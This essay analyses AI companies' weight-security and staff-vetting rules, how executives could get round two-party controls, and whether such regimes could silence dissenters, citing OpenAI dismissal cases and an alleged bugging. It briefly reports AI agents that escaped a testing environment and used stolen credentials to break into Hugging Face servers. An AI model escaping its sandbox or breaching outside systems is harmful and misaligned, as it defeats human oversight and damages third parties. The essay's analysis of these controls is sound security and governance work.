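Real companies fall somewhere between the last two rows. People on a project can usually open most of its files, so several leaks from one project may barely shorten the list of suspects. Leaks from different projects shorten it quickly, since very few people might have access to both a failed safety test and a draft government contract, for example. A dissenter who wants to show a pattern across the company therefore takes the greatest risk.

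Access logs can shorten the list of possible leakers further, because fewer people open a document than have permission to. The tool that OpenAI reportedly uses to trace leaks already identifies who had access to the published information.

This method works better against whistleblowers than against spies, because the company has to know which documents got out. A whistleblower's documents may appear in a newspaper, while a foreign intelligence service has good reason to hide what it has. A whistleblower can reduce the risk by leaking a single, widely read document or by asking a journalist not to publish the originals, but both precautions leave the public with weaker evidence.

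### Rules that bind executives too

An executive attempting an insider power grab might want to copy, alter or run a model without most of the company knowing. Strict security makes this much harder than it is at a company with loose controls, where the executive might need only one cooperative engineer or their own account.

At SL3, several people must approve each full copy of the weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The company fixes the number of copies in advance and records them. An executive who wanted a private copy would have to persuade or deceive the other approvers. Physical limits are even harder to get around by persuasion or deception. RAND's SL4 measures include cables that can carry only a little data, which limit how fast anyone can transfer data, including the chief executive.

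Secret changes to sensitive code also become riskier, because a second person has to approve them and the 24-hour wait at SL4 gives other staff time to block them. RAND recommends regularly comparing the software that protects the weights with a read-only master copy, which would reveal an unauthorised change. It says companies could extend this check to the rest of the system. An executive who wanted to change a model's loyalties would probably tamper with its training, so a company would have to bring training code and data under similar rules.

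RAND says there should be no separate way to use a sufficiently capable model that avoids the normal limits and monitoring. A company that followed this advice couldn't give its chief executive a private, unmonitored version of such a model.

Two-party authorisation also creates a witness. Even if the second person agrees to an improper request, someone other than the executive knows about it, and the approval system can record both names. The witness could tell the board the same day, or an investigator years later. An executive has to weigh that risk before asking.

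The risk of refusal grows with the number of approvals a plan needs. In another invented example, a company has 20 approvers, four of whom would refuse an improper request. If software picks an approver at random each time, the executive has an 80 per cent chance of getting one request approved, but only an 11 per cent chance of getting ten approved in a row. An executive who can choose the approver only has to find one of the other 16 and send every request to that person.

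These rules also apply to dissenters. A researcher who suspects that a model has a hidden loyalty can't examine its weights alone and would have to explain the request to an approver, who might tell the executive involved.

### How leaders could get round the rules

For operations on the weights, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two approvers to be a custodian, someone in the highest vetting tier. But if the same executive decides both approvers' pay and promotion, they may find it hard to refuse a request, even when software picks them at random. Approvers would be more independent if they reported to different managers and no single executive could dismiss them both. The same problem would arise if a company required two people to approve searches of staff records.

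The SL5 Standard emphasises operations that involve covered models and their cryptographic keys, but it lets each company define which actions need two people. A company's leaders could therefore require two people to copy model weights but let one person change the instructions that the company's internal models follow.

Emergency exceptions can also let someone bypass a rule that requires two approvals. NIST advises organisations to consider the risks of waiting for a second approval when public safety requires an immediate response, so a company may reasonably want such an exception. But if the chief executive can declare an emergency alone, the rule binds only other staff. A company could reduce this problem by having its software alert the board whenever someone uses the exception.

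Approvers also need to understand what they are approving. A request to start a training run might give only a code name and the number of chips needed. An approver without access to the project's compartment could confirm that the form is complete but wouldn't know what the run is for, and so would be little use as a witness.

An executive with permission to use the company's best model could ask it for help with a power grab, without needing to copy or alter anything. RAND's strictest storage option is special hardware that never releases the weights, but RAND acknowledges that this doesn't prevent abuse of legitimate ways to use the model. Probably only logs of executives' own sessions would reveal such a request.

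Two-party authorisation may not cover automated research either. Outside the Weight Enclaves, the SL5 Standard allows AI models to write and run experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code, because reviewing all of it would slow the research down. If most research happens this way, an executive could direct much of it without a second person approving each step.

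## Vetting and continuing checks on staff

Two-party authorisation protects the weights only if the company chooses trustworthy people to give the approvals. The company vets them by checking their background, ties and conduct before granting access, and repeats the checks for as long as they have access. Vetting gives the company information that activity logs rarely contain, such as an employee's debts and relatives abroad, and grounds for removing people from sensitive jobs.

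Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies have begun to recruit from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. Anthropic's recruitment for insider-risk jobs rose from 14 in 2025 to 33 so far in 2026, and OpenAI's rose from 9 to 22, according to figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

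### The five sensitivity levels

Under the SL5 Standard, a company assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The level depends on the job's access to covered models and to the infrastructure that protects them, and the company reviews it every year. Thiergart and colleagues describe SenL-1 as the level for ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 as the level for custodians of the weights. They leave the full definitions, the criteria for judging candidates and the operational safeguards to a separate document, the SL5 Task Force's *The Sensitivity Levels Framework* (2025).

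Obligations accumulate from one level to the next.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form; new screening every 18 months; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Much as for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | More frequent screening and closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
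| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees about character and reliability | Acknowledge two-party authorisation; give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | New screening every 13 months; intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Follow custodians' procedures; accept restrictions after leaving the company |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources that a private firm can lawfully use. It screens people again when they move to a higher level or when monitoring turns up a "triggering event", which can include an alert from the activity logs.

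Employees at every level fill in this form, including those who never touch a model. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes checking most employees only for their status and against government lists. It proposes looking more closely at the foreign contacts of people who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons and hacking, and keeping the most rigorous checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. The company would then hold much less private information about people who pose little risk to the weights.

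### How the levels compare with government clearances

A US security clearance is a decision that someone is eligible to see classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* describes three levels (confidential, secret and top secret) and explains that the need-to-know rule still applies to cleared people. A government agency has to sponsor the applicant and judge the results of a background investigation, according to a RAND report on government vetting.

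The SenL system copies the questionnaire, the graded levels and the repeated checks, but the company investigates and decides for itself. It can look for court records and debts, but it can't ask an intelligence service whether an applicant's business partner works for a foreign government. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that companies may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new laws.

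*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes two ways the government could help AI companies vet staff. It could extend its clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists help with vetting among the assistance agencies may offer AI companies.

Thiergart and colleagues list how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices as an open question. The question affects much of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. US government rules offer little guidance because they normally restrict clearances to citizens.

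It is also unclear whether monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate.

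### What the checks look for

The US executive order on access to classified information requires people to have a record of loyalty to the United States, honesty, reliability and sound judgement. They must also be free from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion" and willing to follow the rules for handling secrets. Lang, who directed the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, quotes this test in *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (2022) and observes that scientists and officials have struggled for decades to turn words such as "trustworthiness" and "character" into valid and fair checks.

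Each sign investigators look for suggests a way an adversary might gain influence. Debt makes a bribe more tempting, a hidden affair or a threatened relative could be used for extortion, and careless handling of secrets in one job suggests carelessness in the next. Foreign ties are hard to interpret because so many AI researchers have them. US arms-export rules therefore focus on "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business there, and do not treat nationality alone as a bar. Some security officers would go further than AI companies' usual background checks. Huxiu relays advice to investigate employees' social ties and finances, and even to use polygraphs.

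The concern about grievance comes from research on past spies and from the NIST guidance in the SL5 Standard, which treats "disgruntled behavior" as a possible precursor of insider crime. The passage Lang quotes doesn't mention grievance.

### How well the signs predict harm

Research on convicted spies suggests that checks at hiring miss most future spies because their motives for spying haven't yet developed. Lang reviews the cases of more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War. All but one, Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, seem to have started their government jobs with no intention of doing harm, and developed money troubles, severe grievances or divided loyalties later.

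Continuing checks therefore matter more than the first one. People with top secret clearances used to be reinvestigated only every five years, and some spies said they took advantage of the gap. A few spied more and planned to leave before the next check. The SL5 Standard's intervals of 13 to 18 months leave much less time for this. AI companies may still need stricter checks at hiring than these cases suggest, because a foreign state could train agents specifically to apply for jobs there.

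The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American association, reports that reviews of past cases also found that insiders often showed similar warning signs (INSA, 2020). Like the Defense Department study of convicted employees, these reviews leave out harmless people who showed the same signs.

Very few people with access to classified information are convicted of spying. Two hundred convictions in about 70 years is roughly three a year, and INSA's *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* puts the number of people with that access at about three million, so about one in a million is convicted each year. Many spies escape conviction, so the true rate is higher, but even a sign that made someone ten times as likely to be a spy would mostly pick out innocent people.

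An AI company may have a higher proportion of spies than a larger organization, because it has fewer staff and its secrets are more concentrated. Suppose one has 5,000 employees, including two spies, and that one of the spies and a tenth of everyone else have a serious grievance. A search of all staff for grievances would find one spy and about 500 innocent people. If both spies were among the 170 people with access to the weights, searching only that group would find one spy and about 17 innocent people. Grievances are equally common among innocent staff in both groups, but a security team could speak to 18 people individually, and it would have no reason to collect the complaints of the other 4,830 employees.

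### The case for watching disgruntled staff

Security teams have good reason to take grievances seriously, because a recruiter can exploit them and an angry employee may do harm without being recruited. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievances among the reasons an insider might steal, misuse or tamper with a model. It adds that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

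Technical monitoring also misses some thefts. Lang cites a study of people who took sensitive material out of their organisations, 73 per cent of whom used no technology. Most often they hid the material in a bag or their clothing, and 11 of them memorised it. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, so this evidence supports watching people mainly where the company is protecting algorithmic insights.

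A company can respond to a grievance without increasing surveillance. In a second paper, on the role of human resources, INSA (2020) argues that insider-threat programmes should help employees through difficult times as well as look for bad actors. If an engineer is furious about an unfair pay decision, the company can remove a possible motive for theft by correcting the decision, but not by reading the engineer's messages.

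Punishing critics would also make spies harder to find. Lang thinks colleagues are the best at detecting worrying behaviour, and lists fear of retaliation among the reasons they don't report it. Staff who saw the security team pursue a critic might stop reporting concerns to it.

### Disagreement as a risk sign

The SL5 Standard includes NIST's advice on discontented staff, so it permits the use of grievance as a sign of risk, but it does not define the difference between a reasoned objection and "disgruntled behavior". Even lawful monitoring can discourage people from writing a memo that argues against releasing a model.

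Some definitions used in security research are less favourable to dissenters. Lang adapts another institute's list of insider types, which defines malicious insiders as people who intentionally evade security measures for profit, revenge or "a misguided sense of idealism". Lang adds exposing "perceived malfeasance" to these motives. The definition covers whistleblowers who secretly copy evidence, even if they are right about the wrongdoing, but not those who stay within the rules.

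The US government issued its national insider-threat policy after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave military records to WikiLeaks, as SecurityWeek's *U.S. Government Publishes New Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* recounts. The policy was designed partly to address leaks to the public. An AI company that copies it unchanged will also adopt its broad definition of who counts as a threat.

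Reporting rules also make dissent harder. From SenL-3 upwards, staff must report foreign contacts, which might include a journalist at a British newspaper or a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute. A dissenter who spoke to one of them would have to tell the company or break the agreement by hiding the conversation, and breaking it would give the company a reason to withdraw access.

### Withdrawing access as a penalty

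The SL5 Standard allows companies to suspend access when "risk indicators emerge", so the security team can act before a suspected thief copies anything. Suspension also lets leaders penalise a critic without firing them. A researcher without access to the models may be unable to work, and can no longer examine whatever prompted their criticism.

The standard's personnel rules permit the suspension but do not specify whether the company must give reasons, hear an appeal or set a time limit. The standard assigns operational safeguards to the SenL framework, so a suspended employee's protection depends on that framework and on how the company applies it.

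Government security clearances are an imperfect model for vetting AI company staff. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, describes clearance decisions as often opaque, discretionary and hard to challenge. In *Navy v. Egan*, the US Supreme Court affirmed the president's authority over classified information, which gives this discretion constitutional support, but an AI company's chief executive has no comparable constitutional role.

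Government help with vetting could make unexplained decisions more common at AI companies. Just Security suggests that agencies could withhold sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access. The employee and the manager might then never learn the reason. But an executive couldn't write the recommendation, so it might be harder to use against a critic than a purely internal decision. Just Security also proposes that Congress override California's disclosure rules for certain sensitive AI jobs. That would make it easier to investigate a suspected spy without warning them, but a dissenter in such a job would lose the right to see what an outside investigator had written.

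Employment law may offer staff little protection. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) points out that whistleblower laws often cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous AI project may not break any law. Much of AI employees' pay comes as company shares, which these laws don't explicitly protect. A suspension that led to dismissal could therefore be very expensive for the employee.

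### Loyalty to a country, a duty or an executive

The government's clearance test assesses loyalty to the United States. An AI company might care more about loyalty to the duty to protect the weights and follow the rules, no matter who asks for an exception. Its leaders might also want employees who are loyal to them personally.

These loyalties can lead to different decisions. Suppose the chief executive asks a custodian to approve an unrecorded copy of the weights. A custodian loyal to the executive approves it, and one loyal to the security duty refuses. One loyal mainly to the country might also refuse, but a claim that the government needed the copy in secret could change their mind. A foreign citizen can be as loyal to the security duty as an American, so testing for loyalty to that duty is also the fairest of the three tests for an international workforce.

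The published parts of the SL5 Standard neither permit nor forbid selection for loyalty to executives. The interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5 assess "character and reliability", which an interviewer could do by asking whether candidates had ever broken a confidence or whether they supported the chief executive's plans. The answer to the second question would reveal little about the risk of theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company questioned his loyalty to it before firing him.

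Selecting staff for personal loyalty would weaken security as well as dissent. Custodians take part in every two-party approval of an operation on the weights, so an executive who filled SenL-5 with loyal followers could satisfy the rule without facing any real check. Selecting for loyalty would also exclude people like the OpenAI employees who told senior leaders and the board that the company's secrets were poorly protected.

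The SL5 Standard assigns a level to every position, so executives should be vetted too. But the people who judge an executive's debts and foreign ties would normally work for that executive. Huxiu reports that corporate security teams lack a veto and that about 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk of an adversary compromising their executives. Executives would therefore probably face less thorough checks than most employees, even though an executive with access to the weights could do more damage.

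## What investigations at OpenAI show

Three investigations of OpenAI staff have become public in some detail. In 2024 the company dismissed a researcher who had warned its board about weak security. In autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, and federal prosecutors charged an engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. These cases give some idea of which records OpenAI used and how much it explained afterwards. They can't show how often an investigation ends quietly because a thief resigns or a critic stops complaining, since those investigations rarely reach the newspapers.

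### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. He described his dismissal in a podcast interview in June 2024. The blogger thezvi summarises the interview in *OpenAI #8* and warns that readers are getting only Aschenbrenner's side.

By his account, he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from spies, especially those of the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Reuters later reported that other employees had similar worries about security.

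OpenAI then investigated him. Aschenbrenner says that a team went through all his communications, and that interviewers asked about his views on safety and security, the superalignment team's loyalty to the company, and his actions in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most employees had signed a letter calling on the board to resign, but Aschenbrenner had not. He says he agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter didn't ask for an independent replacement.

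OpenAI's main stated reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was leaking. Six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) in 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner says his team's public mission already included that timescale. The company also called him unforthcoming because he couldn't remember who had received the document, although OpenAI could easily have looked this up in Google Docs.

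Smaller complaints were also made about Aschenbrenner telling a think tank, and a friend in a private message, that he expected the government to take over developing such AI. He says conversations like these were normal at OpenAI, and that several dozen former colleagues agreed.

He lost his job shortly before he would have received shares worth close to $1 million. OpenAI offered him the shares if he signed its exit documents, and he refused.

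The main dispute is whether Aschenbrenner's memo to the board caused his dismissal. He says OpenAI told him that without the memo he would have received only a warning. thezvi concludes that, if this account is true and complete, the leaking charge was at best a pretext. OpenAI had not replied when thezvi wrote, more than a week after the interview. In July 2024 a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

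OpenAI's complaint about the document might have been valid even if the company went looking for a violation because of the memo. A search through all of an employee's messages is likely to find one. Suppose an employee writes 50 messages a day, and one message in 5,000 arguably breaks a confidentiality rule. In six months, or about 125 working days, the employee writes 6,250 messages, and there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one arguably breaks the rule. A company that searched only its critics' messages would find violations only among critics, even if they were no more careless than their colleagues.

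### The three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. METR, which tests AI systems for the risk that people could lose control of them, published a detailed report in late August.

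Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during this investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

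OpenAI said more on October 9, after the three researchers had published a letter about their dismissals. It wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what the specific violations were.

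Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they acted within the company's working norms, and they respond to several rumours. One was that they had leaked information to The Information, which published an article on September 1 about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The article raised the concern that such models might be harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say the article undermined their own work to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that people can't monitor.

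Another rumour was that they had shared a "board-level memo". They write that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

#### Contact with METR and other outsiders

Korbak, whose job included talking to METR, says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with the organization. He says OpenAI gave him this reason only verbally, without details of what he had said or when.

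Balesni was working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says that in his exit call OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, and that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

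OpenAI's statements do not make clear how much the contact with METR mattered. The company did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told the American broadcaster NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). This suggests that the complaint was at least partly about that work. METR declined to comment.

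The two sides also disagree about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers write that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general rule against sharing confidential information but no settled rule about what to tell an evaluator it had invited to read internal records. Dated copies of the policies and of any permission given to Korbak would help settle this, and OpenAI could probably publish most of them without revealing technical secrets.

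#### Access to an executive's email

Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access to help with recruiting. Korbak and colleagues write that when she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's emails appeared in her inbox with nothing to show whose they were. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

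OpenAI's records could confirm or disprove much of this. The IT department should have Wang's requests to remove the permission, and the mail server may show whether she opened one of the executive's messages or many. Activity logs can clear an employee as well as incriminate one, but Wang no longer has access to them. Better access controls might also have prevented the problem, since Wang could not have opened the email if OpenAI had removed the permission when she asked.

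#### Whether OpenAI was retaliating

Balesni says the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext and believes OpenAI punished the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, similar to what an employee has.

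OpenAI denies retaliation. It gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it would still bring in outside evaluators.

There is some reason to doubt that the researchers were dismissed for their opinions alone. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, and OpenAI evidently did not dismiss all 394 employees who signed a petition calling for this. However, few of them would have worked as closely with outside safety organisations as Korbak and Balesni did, so the petition doesn't rule out retaliation for that work.

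The lack of detail makes OpenAI's denial hard to assess. Employers often say little publicly about dismissals, to protect people's privacy or avoid lawsuits, but neither reason fully accounts for a company not giving the employees themselves a written explanation. Korbak says he never received one, and Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to provide one.

Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up, because employees who don't know why OpenAI dismissed the three can't be sure how to avoid being dismissed themselves. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Korbak and colleagues, who have an interest in the dispute, report that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI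 staff showing how widespread the fear is.

#### Personal phones and a letter from Congress

More details emerged in late October. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The three say they never shared confidential OpenAI information with anyone outside the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

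Signal is an encrypted messaging app with a disappearing-messages setting, which deletes a chat's messages after a set time. Leakers may use this setting, as may people who just value privacy. Once the messages are gone, nobody can tell from the setting what they contained, and the employee can't use them to prove that the conversation was harmless. OpenAI had also allowed Redwood and one other organisation to examine its records, so contact with Redwood's staff was not suspicious in itself.

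On October 29, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", although the researchers describe their outside contacts as part of their jobs. In 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of November 13, the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

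The lawmakers had reason to want employees to speak freely, because OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the two employees' warnings about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

### The recorder in the conference room

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The FBI arrested him on October 9. He is presumed innocent unless convicted, and what follows is mostly the prosecution's account.

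OpenAI staff found the recorder on September 30, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that it had been there since about September 28, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there.

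No camera covered the inside of the room when the device was installed. Cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near it on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on September 28, the day someone compiled the recorder's software. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) takes these details from an FBI agent's affidavit.

The FBI also relies on queries to AI tools. About six weeks before the discovery, Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which meeting rooms could hold six or more people, which hosted important meetings and where the company met external partners. Between September 24 and 30, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design a continuous audio recorder with encrypted storage and live listening. The FBI connects this account to Alfozan because it referred to his personal chatbot account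 and the two accounts had identifiers in common. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

By October 5, the room had a camera, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. He left a bag in a printer room the same day. Security staff searched it and found his wallet, his identity document and a second circuit board of the same make as the first. They removed the board before he collected the bag. He later sent the company a list of items he said someone had stolen from the bag, including cash and headphones but not the board.

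The evidence has gaps that the defence could use. No camera filmed the installation, and OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the memory card, so it isn't known whether the device recorded a conversation. OpenAI and the Justice Department say the card's contents were encrypted, but the FBI agent wrote only that they "may have been" encrypted. Alfozan faces one charge, with a maximum sentence of five years.

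Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that his wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia in October on tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The original charge concerns only the interception of conversations, and does not require prosecutors to prove that he worked for a foreign government.

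Bonifacic reports that OpenAI asked its models to identify the recorder. The main evidence in the affidavit is camera footage, logged queries and a circuit board in a bag, none of which depends on the models' answer. A model might have helped investigators find relevant queries among many others. But it is unknown whether any automated system flagged Alfozan's questions before staff found the recorder, and OpenAI had not answered Gioino's question about this when the article appeared.

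If the allegations are true, an employee with an ordinary engineering job tried to record some of the company's most sensitive discussions. Egress limits and alerts on the weights would not have detected this, because conversations aren't stored on the servers they protect. The SL5 Standard's ban on wireless devices in secure rooms is closer to what was needed, but a company would have to extend it to executive meeting rooms and search those rooms regularly.

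### Searching for an explanation or for an offence

The table compares the three investigations.

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Alfozan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Leaking information in a shared document | Mishandling sensitive information more than once | Hiding a recorder in an executive conference room |
| Records | All his communications, by his account | Settings on personal phones, reportedly; access to an executive's email | Camera footage, queries to AI tools, a bag search and the device |
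| Who decides | OpenAI | OpenAI | A federal court |
| Outcome | Dismissal and the loss of shares worth close to $1 million | Dismissal | Arrest and one criminal charge |
| Main dispute | Whether the information was confidential and whether the memo led to the dismissal | Whether they broke clear rules and whether OpenAI was punishing safety work | Whether he is guilty |

The recorder was found one day before the Wall Street Journal reported the researchers' dismissals, but the timing is not evidence that the cases are connected. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of secretly recording meetings, while OpenAI accuses the researchers of mishandling information. The three researchers were safety staff whose work involved known outside contacts.

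Investigators in the recorder case started with the recorder and looked for the person who had planted it, which made ordinary records much more useful. Many employees probably ask which meeting rooms hold six people, and an alert on every such question would mostly flag people planning meetings. Once staff had found a recorder in one of those rooms, the question mattered for only a small number of suspects, and investigators could check it against camera footage.

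By Aschenbrenner's account, the search began with him rather than with a leak. OpenAI was already unhappy with him about the memo, he says, and its team then read his communications until it found the document. It is unclear whether the investigation of Korbak, Wang and Balesni began with a particular leak or with the researchers themselves. How it began affects how much weight to give any violations it found.

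The cases also differ in how far outsiders can test the accusation. Prosecutors had to put evidence in a sworn public document, and Alfozan's lawyers can challenge it before a judge. OpenAI could dismiss the other four without publishing anything, as private employers normally can, and a company sometimes has to act quickly to protect its secrets. But this leaves the public with the accounts of two interested parties and few documents to check them against.

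### Confidentiality rules for safety staff

Safety researchers often know things that would help a thief or a rival, such as weaknesses in a model's safeguards or how the company trains it. Recruiters can deceive them too, so their good intentions are a poor reason to exempt them from the rules for everyone else.

In June 2024, Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, defended a strict rule in response to an open letter from 13 current and former employees of AI companies, which thezvi reproduces. The signatories asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. All four signatories who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

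Achiam thought the last request would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, which could be dangerous even if they meant well. He argued that staff had long been free to voice worries about AI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. In his view, the letter threatened the trust this arrangement relied on.

The arrangement depends on employees knowing what counts as confidential. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details before sharing documents with outsiders, and neither claims a right to leak secrets for the public good. If they are telling the truth, they lost their jobs despite trying to follow the rule Achiam describes. If OpenAI is right, they misjudged what was sensitive or concealed what they had shared. In either case, OpenAI decided what had been off limits after the conversations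 took place.

The limit on what staff can share is especially hard to judge when they work with outside evaluators. An evaluator investigating an incident needs information that the company wouldn't give to the public, and follow-up questions may go beyond what anyone approved in advance. A researcher who answers too freely may reveal secrets, but referring every question to a lawyer may slow down an investigation that the company requested.

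### Missing evidence about the dismissals

It is not publicly known whether tools built to protect weights played any part in the four dismissals. The records described so far are Aschenbrenner's communications, the settings on personal phones and access to an executive's email, and weight monitoring would not have produced any of them. None of the four has been publicly accused of copying weights.

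The dismissals could still be linked to the wider security programme. A team hired to catch spies might have carried out the searches, or OpenAI might have used the version of ChatGPT that reportedly traces leaks. It might equally have relied on human resources staff, lawyers and records that almost any employer keeps. OpenAI has not said publicly which of these it used, so the dismissals don't show whether it repurposed weight security against dissenters.

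In the reported phone check, the researchers may have handed over their phones voluntarily, under threat of dismissal, or because of an agreement they had signed earlier. OpenAI may have looked at only one setting, or it may also have read other conversations, perhaps including messages to lawyers or journalists. These differences matter to an employee who uses a personal phone to keep a complaint out of the company's logs.

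OpenAI's treatment of other employees would be better evidence of whether it retaliated. If it dismissed everyone who shared similar information with outsiders, including people who had never criticised it, that would support its claim that it was enforcing a neutral rule. If others shared such information and kept their jobs, the researchers' suspicion would be more plausible. The House Democrats asked about other staff whom OpenAI had dismissed for raising concerns or talking to safety groups, but a fair comparison would also need to include employees who broke the same rules and were not dismissed.

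## Whether weight security adds to leaders' power over staff

The OpenAI cases don't show whether the company turned weight security against dissenters, so the worry about repurposing rests mainly on an argument. It combines four claims:

1. Leaders can direct the monitoring.
2. The records reveal dissent.
3. Leaders can silence people by acting on the records.
4. Leaders would not have this capacity without weight security.

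Any large employer can already search its staff's email and dismiss the critics it finds, so weight security is responsible only for whatever further power it gives leaders over staff.

### Where the argument comes from

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might develop, comes closest to making the argument directly. It predicts that AI companies will tighten their security and divide staff into silos. The first company to build artificial general intelligence would then hide it for months while using it to speed up research. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether the system was trustworthy.

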